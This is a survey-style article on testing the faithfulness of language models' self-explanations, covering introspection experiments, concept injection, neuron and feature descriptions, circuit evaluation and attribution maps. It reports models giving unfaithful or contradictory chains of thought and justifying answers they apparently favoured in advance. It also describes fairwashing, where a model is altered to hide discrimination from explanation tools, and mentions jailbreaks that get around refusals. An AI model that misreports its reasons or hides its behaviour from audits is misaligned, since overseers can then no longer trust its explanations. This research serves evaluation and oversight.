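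We can't conclude from one example that ratings caused the problem. Mayne and colleagues also compared training stages of Olmo 3, an openly published model, and found signs that its explanations became more faithful in the later stages, when developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Training may give a model an incentive to sound convincing and still make its explanations more faithful overall.

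Training on well-tested explanations can also teach a model to give a certain kind of explanation without teaching it when that explanation is true. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on explanations backed by experiments, then asked it to explain its verdicts on people's behaviour in Reddit posts. The users who requested the verdicts had included their own opinions. Before training, the model almost never cited the user's opinion as a reason. Afterwards, it cited the opinion in 84% of the cases where it had changed the verdict and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't.

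This conclusion doesn't imply that self-explanations are usually false, or that someone must check every one. If a model's reports about one kind of decision have proved right in 95% of tested cases, we have some reason to believe the next one, just as we trust a thermometer we have checked. Li and colleagues are optimistic about self-explanation, but they still say that high-stakes uses require validation by more rigorous methods.

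### People's mistaken reports of their own reasons

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made a similar case about people in a 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None gave the pair's position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position had affected their choice, nearly all said it had not.

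Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people explain their choices, they often do so by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice. They compared people's explanations with the guesses of observers who knew only the situation, and the two often matched. When they match, we don't need to assume that the person knows something the observer doesn't.

In psychology, a confabulation is a false account that the speaker sincerely believes. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) cite confabulation as a reason for caution about language models. They also cite research on memory, in which people can appear to inspect what they have stored when they are actually judging by how familiar something feels.

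This comparison is a reason to test language models, but it isn't evidence that they make the same mistakes. It also suggests a test in which researchers give a model and an outsider the same information and see whether the model does better.

### Testing the model against an outsider

Binder, Chua and colleagues developed what is now the standard test of introspection in *Looking Inward* (2024). By their definition, a model knows a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and asked the same question, does not. A model's report that it is GPT-4o would probably fail this test because a developer is likely to have put that fact in the training data or the prompt.

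Their main experiment approximates the definition in four steps:

1. Run model A on many prompts and record a simple property of each answer, such as its second letter or whether it is an even number.
2. Train A to predict these properties from hypothetical questions, such as "Suppose you were asked to continue this sequence. Would your answer be even?"
3. Train model B on the same records of A's behaviour.
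4. Test both on datasets that were not used in training, and compare how well they predict A.

The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B, from Meta, predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while OpenAI's GPT-4o managed 31.8% after training on Llama's behaviour. When the researchers reversed the roles, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain both results. More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

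The models also seemed to learn more about themselves than the training examples contained. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should predict a 70% probability that the second letter is "a". The training examples gave only the most likely answer, not the probabilities. Training on them nevertheless reduced the average error in Llama's predicted probabilities on an animal-naming task from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. GPT-4o's error fell only to 21.3 after training on the same examples. Llama improved less on other properties.

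Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". Another model trying to predict that letter would start from its own continuation, which might be a different mountain.

If this is right, the model has a limited kind of privileged access. It can run its own answering process without writing the answer down, and without necessarily observing that process or identifying why it favours Fuji. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that anyone else who can run the model can get the same information by asking it to complete the sentence.

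### Why later papers cite the same study in opposite ways

Mayne and colleagues cite *Looking Inward* as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, while Karvonen and colleagues cite it as finding no such knowledge when hints are involved. Both are right, because the paper reports experiments with different results.

In the less often cited experiment, the researchers trained models to predict whether they would give in to pressure, for instance by changing an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it with 76.5% accuracy. Both did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

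Models also failed to predict features of their longer answers, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. They did no better than guessing the most common response. This fits self-simulation, because a model can't compose a whole review in the single pass it has before replying.

The pressure result is more relevant to this test than the second-letter result, because people who ask a model to explain itself usually want to know what influenced it. In the study, an outsider with the same evidence answered that question just as well as the model did.

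### Evidence for an advantage

Li and colleagues got a different result with hints. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict what Qwen3-8B would answer if a hint were removed from a question. In a second task, they replaced some of Qwen's activations with those computed for a different sentence, and the trained model had to predict the effect on Qwen's output. In the scores below, a prediction is correct only if it correctly states both whether the output changes and what it changes to.

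| What the explainer predicts about Qwen3-8B | Qwen, trained | Llama, trained | Qwen, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Effect of replacing activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |

This scoring favours Qwen, because Qwen can find its answer without the hint by working through the question, while Llama has to predict another model's answer. Qwen still did better when Li and colleagues scored only whether the answer would change, with 87.0 to Llama's 70.5 on a measure that gives equal weight to changed and unchanged answers.

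A third task shows that some apparent self-knowledge comes from the explainer having internals compatible with those of the model it explains. The researchers gave explainers a feature from inside Llama-3.1-8B and asked what kind of text activated it. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100, ahead of Qwen's 70.3, but Llama-3-8B, an earlier and separate model, scored 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 at first. Its score rose to 74.1 when the researchers started its training with a component that translated the 8B model's activations into the 70B model's format.

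An explainer can therefore do well here without being the same model, as long as it represents information in a similar way. Singh and colleagues argue that this follows from the architecture and shouldn't count as introspection in the psychological sense. Their objection applies less to the hint result because that task uses only text.

Mayne and colleagues looked for an advantage without training any model to explain itself. They took explanations that had helped observers predict a model's answers and replaced each with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. They then compared what share of the observers' errors each set of explanations removed.

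| Model family | Its own explanations | Explanations from other families | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |

The differences, computed from unrounded scores, are consistent but small. Explanations substituted from an outsider delivered between 88% and 95% of the benefit. Some of the remaining advantage may come from reasoning that the model wrote before answering, which the outsider didn't see. This can't explain the Gemma result, because the Gemma models don't write separate reasoning.

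Even the Gemma result doesn't require a model to have access to how it made a particular decision. Suppose a model generally gives cholesterol a lot of weight when it judges the risk of heart disease. It may mention cholesterol when explaining its judgement of one patient and rely on it again for the next, without checking what drove the first judgement. The explanation would help observers because it reflects a stable tendency, but it wouldn't reveal an unusual influence on one decision, such as a misleading sentence in a patient's notes.

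### Evidence against an advantage

Karvonen and colleagues ran the standard test on the varied behaviour collected by their CHIVE pipeline. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each model trained on 23,944 claims about itself and, in a separate run, on the same number about the other model. They then tested the models on more than 1,300 new claims about each model.

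Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. All four trained predictors matched or nearly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either model's behaviour and only read the conversation. This suggests that the predictors mostly learned what a capable outsider could infer from the text.

The result is hard to reconcile with that of Li and colleagues, who compared models of the same two families and size. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ, but suggest two possible reasons. Privileged access may be fragile, appearing in some experiments and not others. Or a model may need to learn how it generally behaves before it can use any private information. Learning this would take longer for thousands of varied behaviours than for one kind of hint, so their training may have stopped too early.

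Answer length might also matter. The clearest advantages are for a letter, a number or a multiple-choice option, which a model could work out before replying. CHIVE's behaviours mostly occur in longer answers, where self-simulation should be harder. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Llama had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer under pressure.

The outsider can be a simple classifier rather than another language model. In one experiment that Singh and colleagues re-examined, a model had to predict a label that researchers had computed from its internal states. The label measured how strongly those states represented a true fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt suggested Rome instead. A classifier that saw only a representation of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well as the model. Its accuracy was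 50% compared with Llama's 46%, and 57% compared with Gemma's 48%.

The classifier's result shows that the models could have succeeded without examining their internal states, though they may not have used the names in the same way, since the classifier learned from more examples than they had. The strength of a claim of privileged access therefore depends on how good the best outside observer in the comparison is.

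### Self-explanations that follow a change in behaviour

A model might predict itself well because it learned facts about itself in training. If so, its reports should become outdated when its behaviour changes. To test this, Binder and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it to imitate 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

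Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a stronger effect. They recorded how removing part of a prompt changed Qwen3-8B's answers, then trained the model to explain itself using these fixed records. This training changed the model's behaviour, so some records became false. A penalty during training limited how far the behaviour could change.

Where the records and the model's new behaviour disagreed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals of requests. The model had learned to explain its current behaviour more accurately than the behaviour described in its training data. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

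Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen on records of Llama's behaviour, although the two models behaved the same way in only 53% of cases. Qwen's explanations still matched its own behaviour better than Llama's, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Memorising the records would not easily explain this result. Tests inside the network also suggest that the explanations reuse some of the computation behind the answers.

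In another test, the researchers taught the model new answers to nonsense questions without giving it any explanations. It correctly predicted how removing a hint would affect 90.5% of its new answers. A version that had never seen the nonsense questions did no better than chance, but it had less evidence to work from. The comparison therefore shows that the model's explanations reflected its new behaviour, but it doesn't establish that an equally informed outsider would have failed. Each model in the study learned to explain only one kind of influence, so we don't know whether the effect extends to open-ended questions.

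Singh and colleagues consider an experiment by Dillon Plunkett and others the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained two OpenAI models to choose between products such as refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people. The team assigned each person random weights for five features and never showed the models those weights. The models' reports of how much weight they gave each feature correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with close to 0 for versions without this training.

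Because the weights are random, a model can't succeed through common sense. But training on the choices might also have taught the model a fact such as "this person cares most about energy use", which it could recall without monitoring any decision. An outsider allowed to collect many of the model's choices can also estimate the weights statistically, as Plunkett's team did to check the reports.

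### Injecting a concept into a model

Most of these tests ask a model about its behaviour. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) instead changed the model's internal state and checked whether it reported the change. Researchers cannot distinguish real introspection from confabulation through conversation alone, but here the researcher knows the right answer because he made the change.

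In concept injection, a researcher finds a pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as the sea, and adds it to the model's activations while the model processes a prompt. In the prompt, the researcher tells the model that they may inject "thoughts" and asks what it detects. In other trials, the researcher injects nothing.

Singh and colleagues describe how they obtained the pattern for their own version. They record the activation h for a word in a neutral request, subtract the average μ over 32 such words, and scale the result to length 1:

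v = (h − μ) / ‖h − μ‖

They then add αv to the model's activations, where α sets the strength of the injection.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed an injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, according to *Introspection or entropy?*, which re-examines the finding in open models. That rate is low, but false alarms matter too, because a model that tended to report injected thoughts regardless would also do so when there were none. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts.

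Singh and colleagues accept that the task requires information from inside the model, since the prompt doesn't reveal whether an injection occurred. But they question what the model is detecting. An injection is the only unusual event in the original design, so a model that can only tell that something is odd will score as well as one that recognises a change to its activations.

The researchers added a third condition to separate these possibilities. They put sentences such as "You are obsessed with [concept]" at the start of the prompt and did not change the activations. The table shows how often three models reported an injection when their only choices were "injection" and "no injection".

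| What the researchers did | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| Injected a concept | 10.9% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Changed only the prompt | 48.5% | 32.9% | 3.8% |

Gemma would appear to pass the original test, since it detected some injections and raised no false alarms. But it reported an injection far more often when the researchers had changed only the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which reproduced Lindsey's pattern more clearly, also reported changed prompts as injections.

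The two-option version is a little unfair, because a model that detects the strange prompt has no option for reporting it and may choose "injection" as the closer answer. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, "prompt manipulation". The models still did not reliably distinguish injections from prompt manipulation. With one wording, Llama-3.1-70B labelled real injections as injections 40.2% of the time and as prompt manipulation 37.6% of the time.

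Llama's answers still carried some information. With the same wording, its answers indicated an injection in only 17.3% of the trials where the researchers had changed just the prompt, so they differed between the two situations even though they didn't identify them correctly. The new condition weakens the case for introspection in open models and exposes a gap in the original design. It doesn't settle what Claude can do, because Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey studied, and Lindsey reports that models have some ability to distinguish earlier internal states from text they have read.

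For Singh and colleagues, introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own state as a state, rather than merely react to it. They give the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain size. The rule could detect injections reliably without monitoring anything in their sense.

A reliable rule of that kind would still be useful to someone who wants to know why a loan application failed. The mechanism matters because it determines when the reports will be wrong. A rule that responds to size will miss a small injection and raise a false alarm when an ordinary prompt produces a large activation. Tests that include only large injections and normal-sized ordinary activations would not reveal either error.

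### Better evidence can still be wrong

Privileged access would make a model's report better evidence than the same statement from an equally capable outsider, but the report could still be wrong. The model might have access to only some causes of its behavior, misread them, or report them inaccurately. Mayne and colleagues tested models on questions that gave the models no obvious incentive to mislead, and say it is unknown how faithfulness on such questions relates to faithfulness when models do have that incentive.

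How much a report is worth depends on how often the model makes it when it is true and how often when it is false. Karvonen and colleagues measured both rates for Qwen3-8B after training it to predict the effects of prompt edits. They asked whether removing a hint, or a user's opinion, would change its answer. Half of the cases were ones where it would, so the chance that a "yes" is correct is:

rate of "yes" when true / (rate of "yes" when true + rate of "yes" when false)

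For the Reddit judgements, the model answered "yes" in 82% of the cases with a real influence and 9% of those without one, so a "yes" was correct about 90% of the time (0.82 / (0.82 + 0.09)). For multiple-choice questions with hints, the rates were 83% and 53%, so a "yes" was correct only about 61% of the time. The model detected real influences about equally well in both settings, but it also answered "yes" for many hints that had made no difference.

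Claude Opus 4.8 answered the same questions about Qwen using only the conversation. When it answered "yes", it was correct about 85% of the time for the Reddit judgements and 88% for the multiple-choice questions. Qwen's report was therefore slightly better evidence than Claude's in one setting and much worse in the other.

These figures also depend on how often users' opinions change the verdict. If they changed only one Reddit verdict in ten, Qwen's "yes" would be correct about half the time, even with the same two error rates.

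## Searching for counterexamples

Error rates like Qwen's measure how often an explanation fails on one set of cases. The explanation may still fail on other inputs, including some too rare to appear in that set. Researchers use random samples to estimate how often an explanation fails on ordinary inputs, and they search deliberately for any input where it fails.

### Failure rates and the existence of failures

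Suppose the bank draws 300 applications at random, tests the stated reason for each decision and finds no failures. If the reason were wrong for a share p of all applications, the chance of finding no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0099, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. For other sample sizes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases when no failures are found.

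If the bank handles 100,000 applications a year, a failure rate of 1% would still mean 1,000 wrong explanations, possibly all for the same sort of applicant. A random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up one applicant in a thousand, so the explanation could be wrong for the entire group without the bank noticing.

In an adversarial search, a person or program tries inputs that seem likely to break the explanation and uses the results to choose the next ones. If 40 of 50 inputs break the explanation, it has serious gaps, but that doesn't mean it fails 80% of the time in ordinary use, because the inputs were chosen to break it. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, since a better searcher might have found a failure.

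One counterexample refutes a universal claim. If two applications that differ only in postcode reliably get different decisions, the claim that the model never uses postcode is false. The same pair is very weak evidence against the claim that postcode changes at most 2% of decisions. Testing that claim requires a representative sample of applications.

When an explanation fails on a counterexample, researchers often want to keep it and narrow its scope. Suppose low income does not explain a model's refusals of self-employed applicants. Restricting the claim to salaried applicants is legitimate if anyone can tell whether the claim covers a case before seeing the model's decision, and if the narrower claim holds on new cases. "Low income explains refusals, apart from a few unusual ones" fails the first condition, because nobody can tell which cases are unusual until the explanation has failed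 on them.

### Descriptions of neurons and features

Researchers often describe a neuron by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and writing down what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that this can be misleading. One neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs when tested on questions from the website Quora, to sentences that began with a date when tested on Wikipedia, and to characters taking things out of pockets and bags when tested on novels. Across four collections of text, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Someone who had looked only at the Quora questions would have written a convincing description that didn't fit the Wikipedia sentences.

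A description of a neuron can fail because the neuron stays inactive on an input that fits the description or activates on one that doesn't. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested for both failures in 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions, written by GPT-4, had scored highly on the usual test. The neuron activated 64% of the time when an input fit its description, and the input fit the description 50% of the time when the neuron activated. One neuron described as "days of the week" activated on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

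The usual test missed these failures because it used only ten texts, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". Only a text containing "2001" can expose the error. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts will.

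When a feature fails to activate on a text that fits its description, either the description or the feature may be at fault. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using descriptions in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a feature, asked it for ten similar ones and counted how many of these also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

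A text could also fail to activate a feature because GPT-4.1-mini had imitated the feature's examples poorly. To rule this out, people rated 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature, mixed with other texts and unlabeled. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. About 6% of these apparently clear features therefore miss at least half of what they seem to detect. If a company used such a feature to watch for harmful requests, many would go undetected. Most features did well, but the researchers had already excluded rare features and any that stopped responding when the example texts were shortened.

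A failure like this is often a reason to narrow the description. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, expose overly broad descriptions by looking for sentences that are similar to a feature's examples but do not activate it. *SAGE* (2025) automates the whole cycle. One language model proposes descriptions, another writes texts to test them, and a reviewer model accepts, rejects or refines each description based on the measured activations.

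Whether an input is a counterexample depends on what the description claims. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that a feature that tracks a grammatical contrast should still track it when the vocabulary changes, but a feature for one particular word need not stay active once that word is removed.

### Features for reasoning

The claim that a feature represents reasoning is far more ambitious, because such a feature should respond to reasoning in any wording and ignore text that merely sounds like reasoning. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested features that researchers would normally select by comparing activations on written-out reasoning with activations on ordinary web text.

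They first inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature, such as "wait" or "let", into ordinary text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the top 100 features became more active, though some of these effects were weak. In the main results, between 23% and 66% of the features showed large effects.

The researchers then took 248 features that had not responded to the inserted words and had Gemini 3 Pro search for counterexamples over up to ten rounds. It wrote ordinary text meant to activate the feature, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that opened with "Okay, the biggest issue". It also reworded real reasoning to stop the feature from activating while keeping the meaning the same. None of the 248 met the researchers' definition of a reasoning feature.

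Ma and colleagues suggest that this happens because training penalises a sparse autoencoder for using many features at once. A recurring word like "wait" always pushes the activation in the same direction, so a single feature can capture it, while the rest of the reasoning varies from text to text and spreads over many directions. Suppose the word contributes 1 in its own direction, and the varying part has the same overall strength but spreads evenly over 100 directions, at about 0.1 in each. If the penalty subtracts 0.2 from every contribution and sets those below 0.2 to zero, 0.8 of the word's contribution remains. By the formula in the paper, the varying part keeps at most about 5% of its energy (its squared strength).

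The counterexamples refute the claim that any of these features tracks reasoning and nothing else. They don't show how often the features misfire on ordinary text, and on average the features distinguished reasoning from web text fairly well. A search this thorough might also find counterexamples to many features that people consider well understood. Running it on some of those would help us judge how strongly a score of zero out of 248 counts against these features. The result also doesn't rule out that a model represents reasoning across many features together.

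### Circuits

Adversarial tests of circuits have concentrated on one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small is given text such as "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to" and should continue with "Mary". The proposed circuit has 26 attention heads, which are components that move information between words. To test it, researchers replace the activations outside the circuit, for instance with those computed for a different input. If the circuit accounts for the model's behavior on the task, the output should hardly change.

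In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked at the worst cases, whereas most studies reported the average change. They tested every pairing of 1,000 sentences with 1,000 replacement sentences and measured how far the circuit's output probabilities diverged from the model's, with 0 meaning identical. The divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. The sentences with the largest divergences often involved a kiss or a necklace, so parts of the model outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts.

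A circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions also did badly on ordinary inputs. It tended to predict the word "file" when that word appeared only in the replacement text. A third circuit, which completes phrases like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year, did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's.

Some of the divergence may come from the paper's more varied replacement sentences, since those in earlier tests differed from the originals only in the names. The paper defends using varied replacements and calculates how many random cases such a test needs. The worst of 59 random cases has a 95% chance of being at least as bad as the 95th percentile. The same calculation gives 299 cases for the 99th percentile, essentially the bank's sample of 300.

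An average can also hide failures on the inputs the model gets wrong, which are the ones people most want explained. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested four IOI circuits found by different methods. The circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences it completed correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. GPT-2 small made only 225 errors on one set of 26,000 sentences. At that error rate, a circuit that reproduces 99.5% of the correct answers and 15.2% of the errors agrees with the model 98.8% of the time.

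Such a circuit may explain how the model succeeds, but it does little to explain why the model fails. When the researchers restored omitted heads at selected positions in the sentence, the share of errors reproduced on new data rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, with a loss of 0.41 percentage points on correct answers. Random additions of a similar size did worse.

Some of the gap arises because a model's errors tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, the gap shrank in several tests on science questions but persisted for every IOI circuit.

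The IOI circuit also led to a risky prediction that came true. According to *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced it, the circuit finds the recipient by detecting which name appears twice and avoiding it. Mentioning the recipient a second time should therefore cause errors, and on such sentences the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. The paper acknowledges that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit. The result is still good evidence that the model uses repeated names, even though the later tests show that the circuit leaves a lot out.

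Calling something *the* circuit for a task implies that it is the only one, so a second circuit that works equally well is a counterexample. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, using common words in some runs and rare words in others. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one group of words generally worked for the others too. Even repeated runs with equally common words produced different circuits. Two different circuit diagrams are therefore not good evidence that a model has two ways of doing the task.

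### Contradictory answers

A chain of thought can also fail by contradicting another one. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, searched for such contradictions with 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", without planting hints in the prompts. A model that answers Yes to both questions, or No to both, must be wrong about one of them.

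Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked about the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it correctly answered No, on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered No, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The second answer is wrong, and the model gave it in 126 of 200 attempts. Each argument looks passable alone, but the model did not apply either one consistently.

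Models sometimes make random errors, so the researchers counted a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to be biased towards Yes or No across the whole group of similar questions, and its wrong answers had to match that bias.

| Model | Pairs that met the standard |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.42% |
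| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Sonnet's figure represents two pairs, and the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 0.15%. The failure rates are for this set of questions, which mostly compare closely matched items, and could be very different for other questions. When the researchers collected more answers from eight of the better models, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the standard.

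A contradictory pair shows that the model did not follow one stable rule, but it doesn't show what the model did instead. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that models often favour an answer first and then construct an argument for it. They could partly detect this preference in the models' activations before the reasoning began. They acknowledge another possibility, that the order of the question affects which facts a model recalls. In that case, the chain of thought might accurately report the recalled facts but omit why the model recalled those facts in particular.

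An explanation that omits a cause is harder to refute than one that states a false cause. When Karvonen and colleagues ran their CHIVE pipeline on a reasoning model, it surfaced some actions that nobody could have predicted from the chain of thought. The chain of thought did not state a false cause, so there was no prediction to disprove.

GPT-5.2 justified its answer to the dilemma about the swerving car with a principle of not taking active measures. By that principle, it should also not have swerved when the men and women changed places, but it did swerve. Mayne and colleagues saw similar behaviour from Claude Opus 4.5 on the same question.

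Each model answered each version only once, so repeated runs would be needed to rule out a chance reversal. If the reversal is real, it refutes the principle as stated. Someone could narrow the principle to "avoid active measures unless swerving would save women at the expense of men". That revision would be legitimate because it could be tested on new dilemmas, but it would turn a neutral-sounding reason into one about gender. The case doesn't show that such reversals are common. In these dilemmas, changes to what the researchers call social values made highly misleading explanations only about 10% more likely.

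### Asking a model what would change its answer

After a model predicts heart disease, a doctor might ask what change would reverse the prediction, and the model might answer that a blood pressure of 110 would be enough. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested such claims from seven models by rerunning each model on the changed input.

The researchers used small sets of features, such as age and education for predicting income, and collected each model's prediction for every combination of values. They therefore knew the smallest change that would reverse each prediction. They asked for explanations once without restrictions and once with an instruction to change the values as little as possible.

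Without restrictions, 97% of the proposed changes on the income data reversed the prediction, but most were far larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to change a cheap house's details so that it would be worth over $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. Such an answer is true but nearly useless, like telling the refused applicant that an income of £1 million would have been enough.

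When the models had to make the smallest change, the share of their changes that worked on the income data fell to 36%. Across all three datasets, they found the exact minimum 14.9% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset. A change that doesn't work is worse for the user than one that is larger than necessary, because an applicant who raises their income to the stated figure would still be refused.

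Random variation near the boundary explains little of the failures. The researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed proposals failed under every wording. Models can also calculate the distance measure used in the test. More likely, they can't predict their own answers precisely enough. However, the tasks were artificial, and the newest of these models dates from early 2025.

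### Maps that change when the prediction does not

An attribution map, such as a saliency map, scores how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) reports experiments in which small changes to images substantially altered their maps, even though the images looked identical, the classification stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed. A reader would expect the original and altered images to have the same map.

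*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a geometric explanation for why an attribution map can change abruptly when the output barely changes. Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces that join at edges. The output is continuous across an edge, but the slope, which many maps are based on, jumps. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two numbers, a and b. With a = 0.500 and b = 0.499, the output is 0.500, and a slope-based map gives all the credit to a. Raising b to 0.501 raises the output only to 0.501, but the map now gives all the credit to b.

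Both maps correctly give the slope at their own point, but neither shows what matters to the decision in general, since a and b matter almost equally here. An altered map is therefore a counterexample to the claim that the map shows what matters in general, but not necessarily to the claim that it gives the local slope. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, similarly found that tiny input changes could alter the concepts identified by sparse autoencoders with little effect on the model's activations.

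Developers can reduce the problem by training networks to have smoother slopes. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a combination of such methods kept the maps approximately constant under attack. But stability doesn't prove faithfulness, because a map that never changed would be perfectly stable. In *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, Manna and Sett (2024) propose a test for explanations that fail to change when they should. They look for small edits to a text that reverse the prediction and check whether the explanation changes too. They consider passing this test necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

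Someone who controls the model can also manipulate its explanation maps. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) describes how to alter a model so that it produces almost any chosen map while its predicted probabilities stay the same on all the data. Developers can also fool tools that explain a decision by trying artificial variations of the input. They can build a model that discriminates against realistic applicants but treats the artificial ones fairly, so the tool will report no discrimination. A regulator who receives only the bank's maps could miss the discrimination, but submitting realistic pairs of applications that differ in one attribute could still expose it.

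## Changing the model's internal state

Submitting paired applications can show that a bank's model uses the postcode, but not how the model uses it. Engineers who have the weights can investigate this by pausing a run partway, overwriting some of the activations and letting the rest of the network continue from the new values.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which he pictured as the rungs of a ladder. Association questions are about whether A tends to occur with B. Intervention questions are about whether changing A changes B. Counterfactual questions are about whether B would have been different in one case that has already happened if A had been different. Evidence from one rung does not, by itself, answer a question on a higher rung.

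*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to a language model that refuses harmful requests but sometimes complies with them when given a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around its refusals.

| Rung | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Predicts refusals from the activations at one layer | An outside classifier can read refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
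| Intervention | Overwrites those activations and compares refusal rates | Changing this layer changes refusals on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism, or the change will stop new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | Takes one successful jailbreak and finds a change that would have led to a refusal | The change would have worked on this prompt | The change would work on other prompts |

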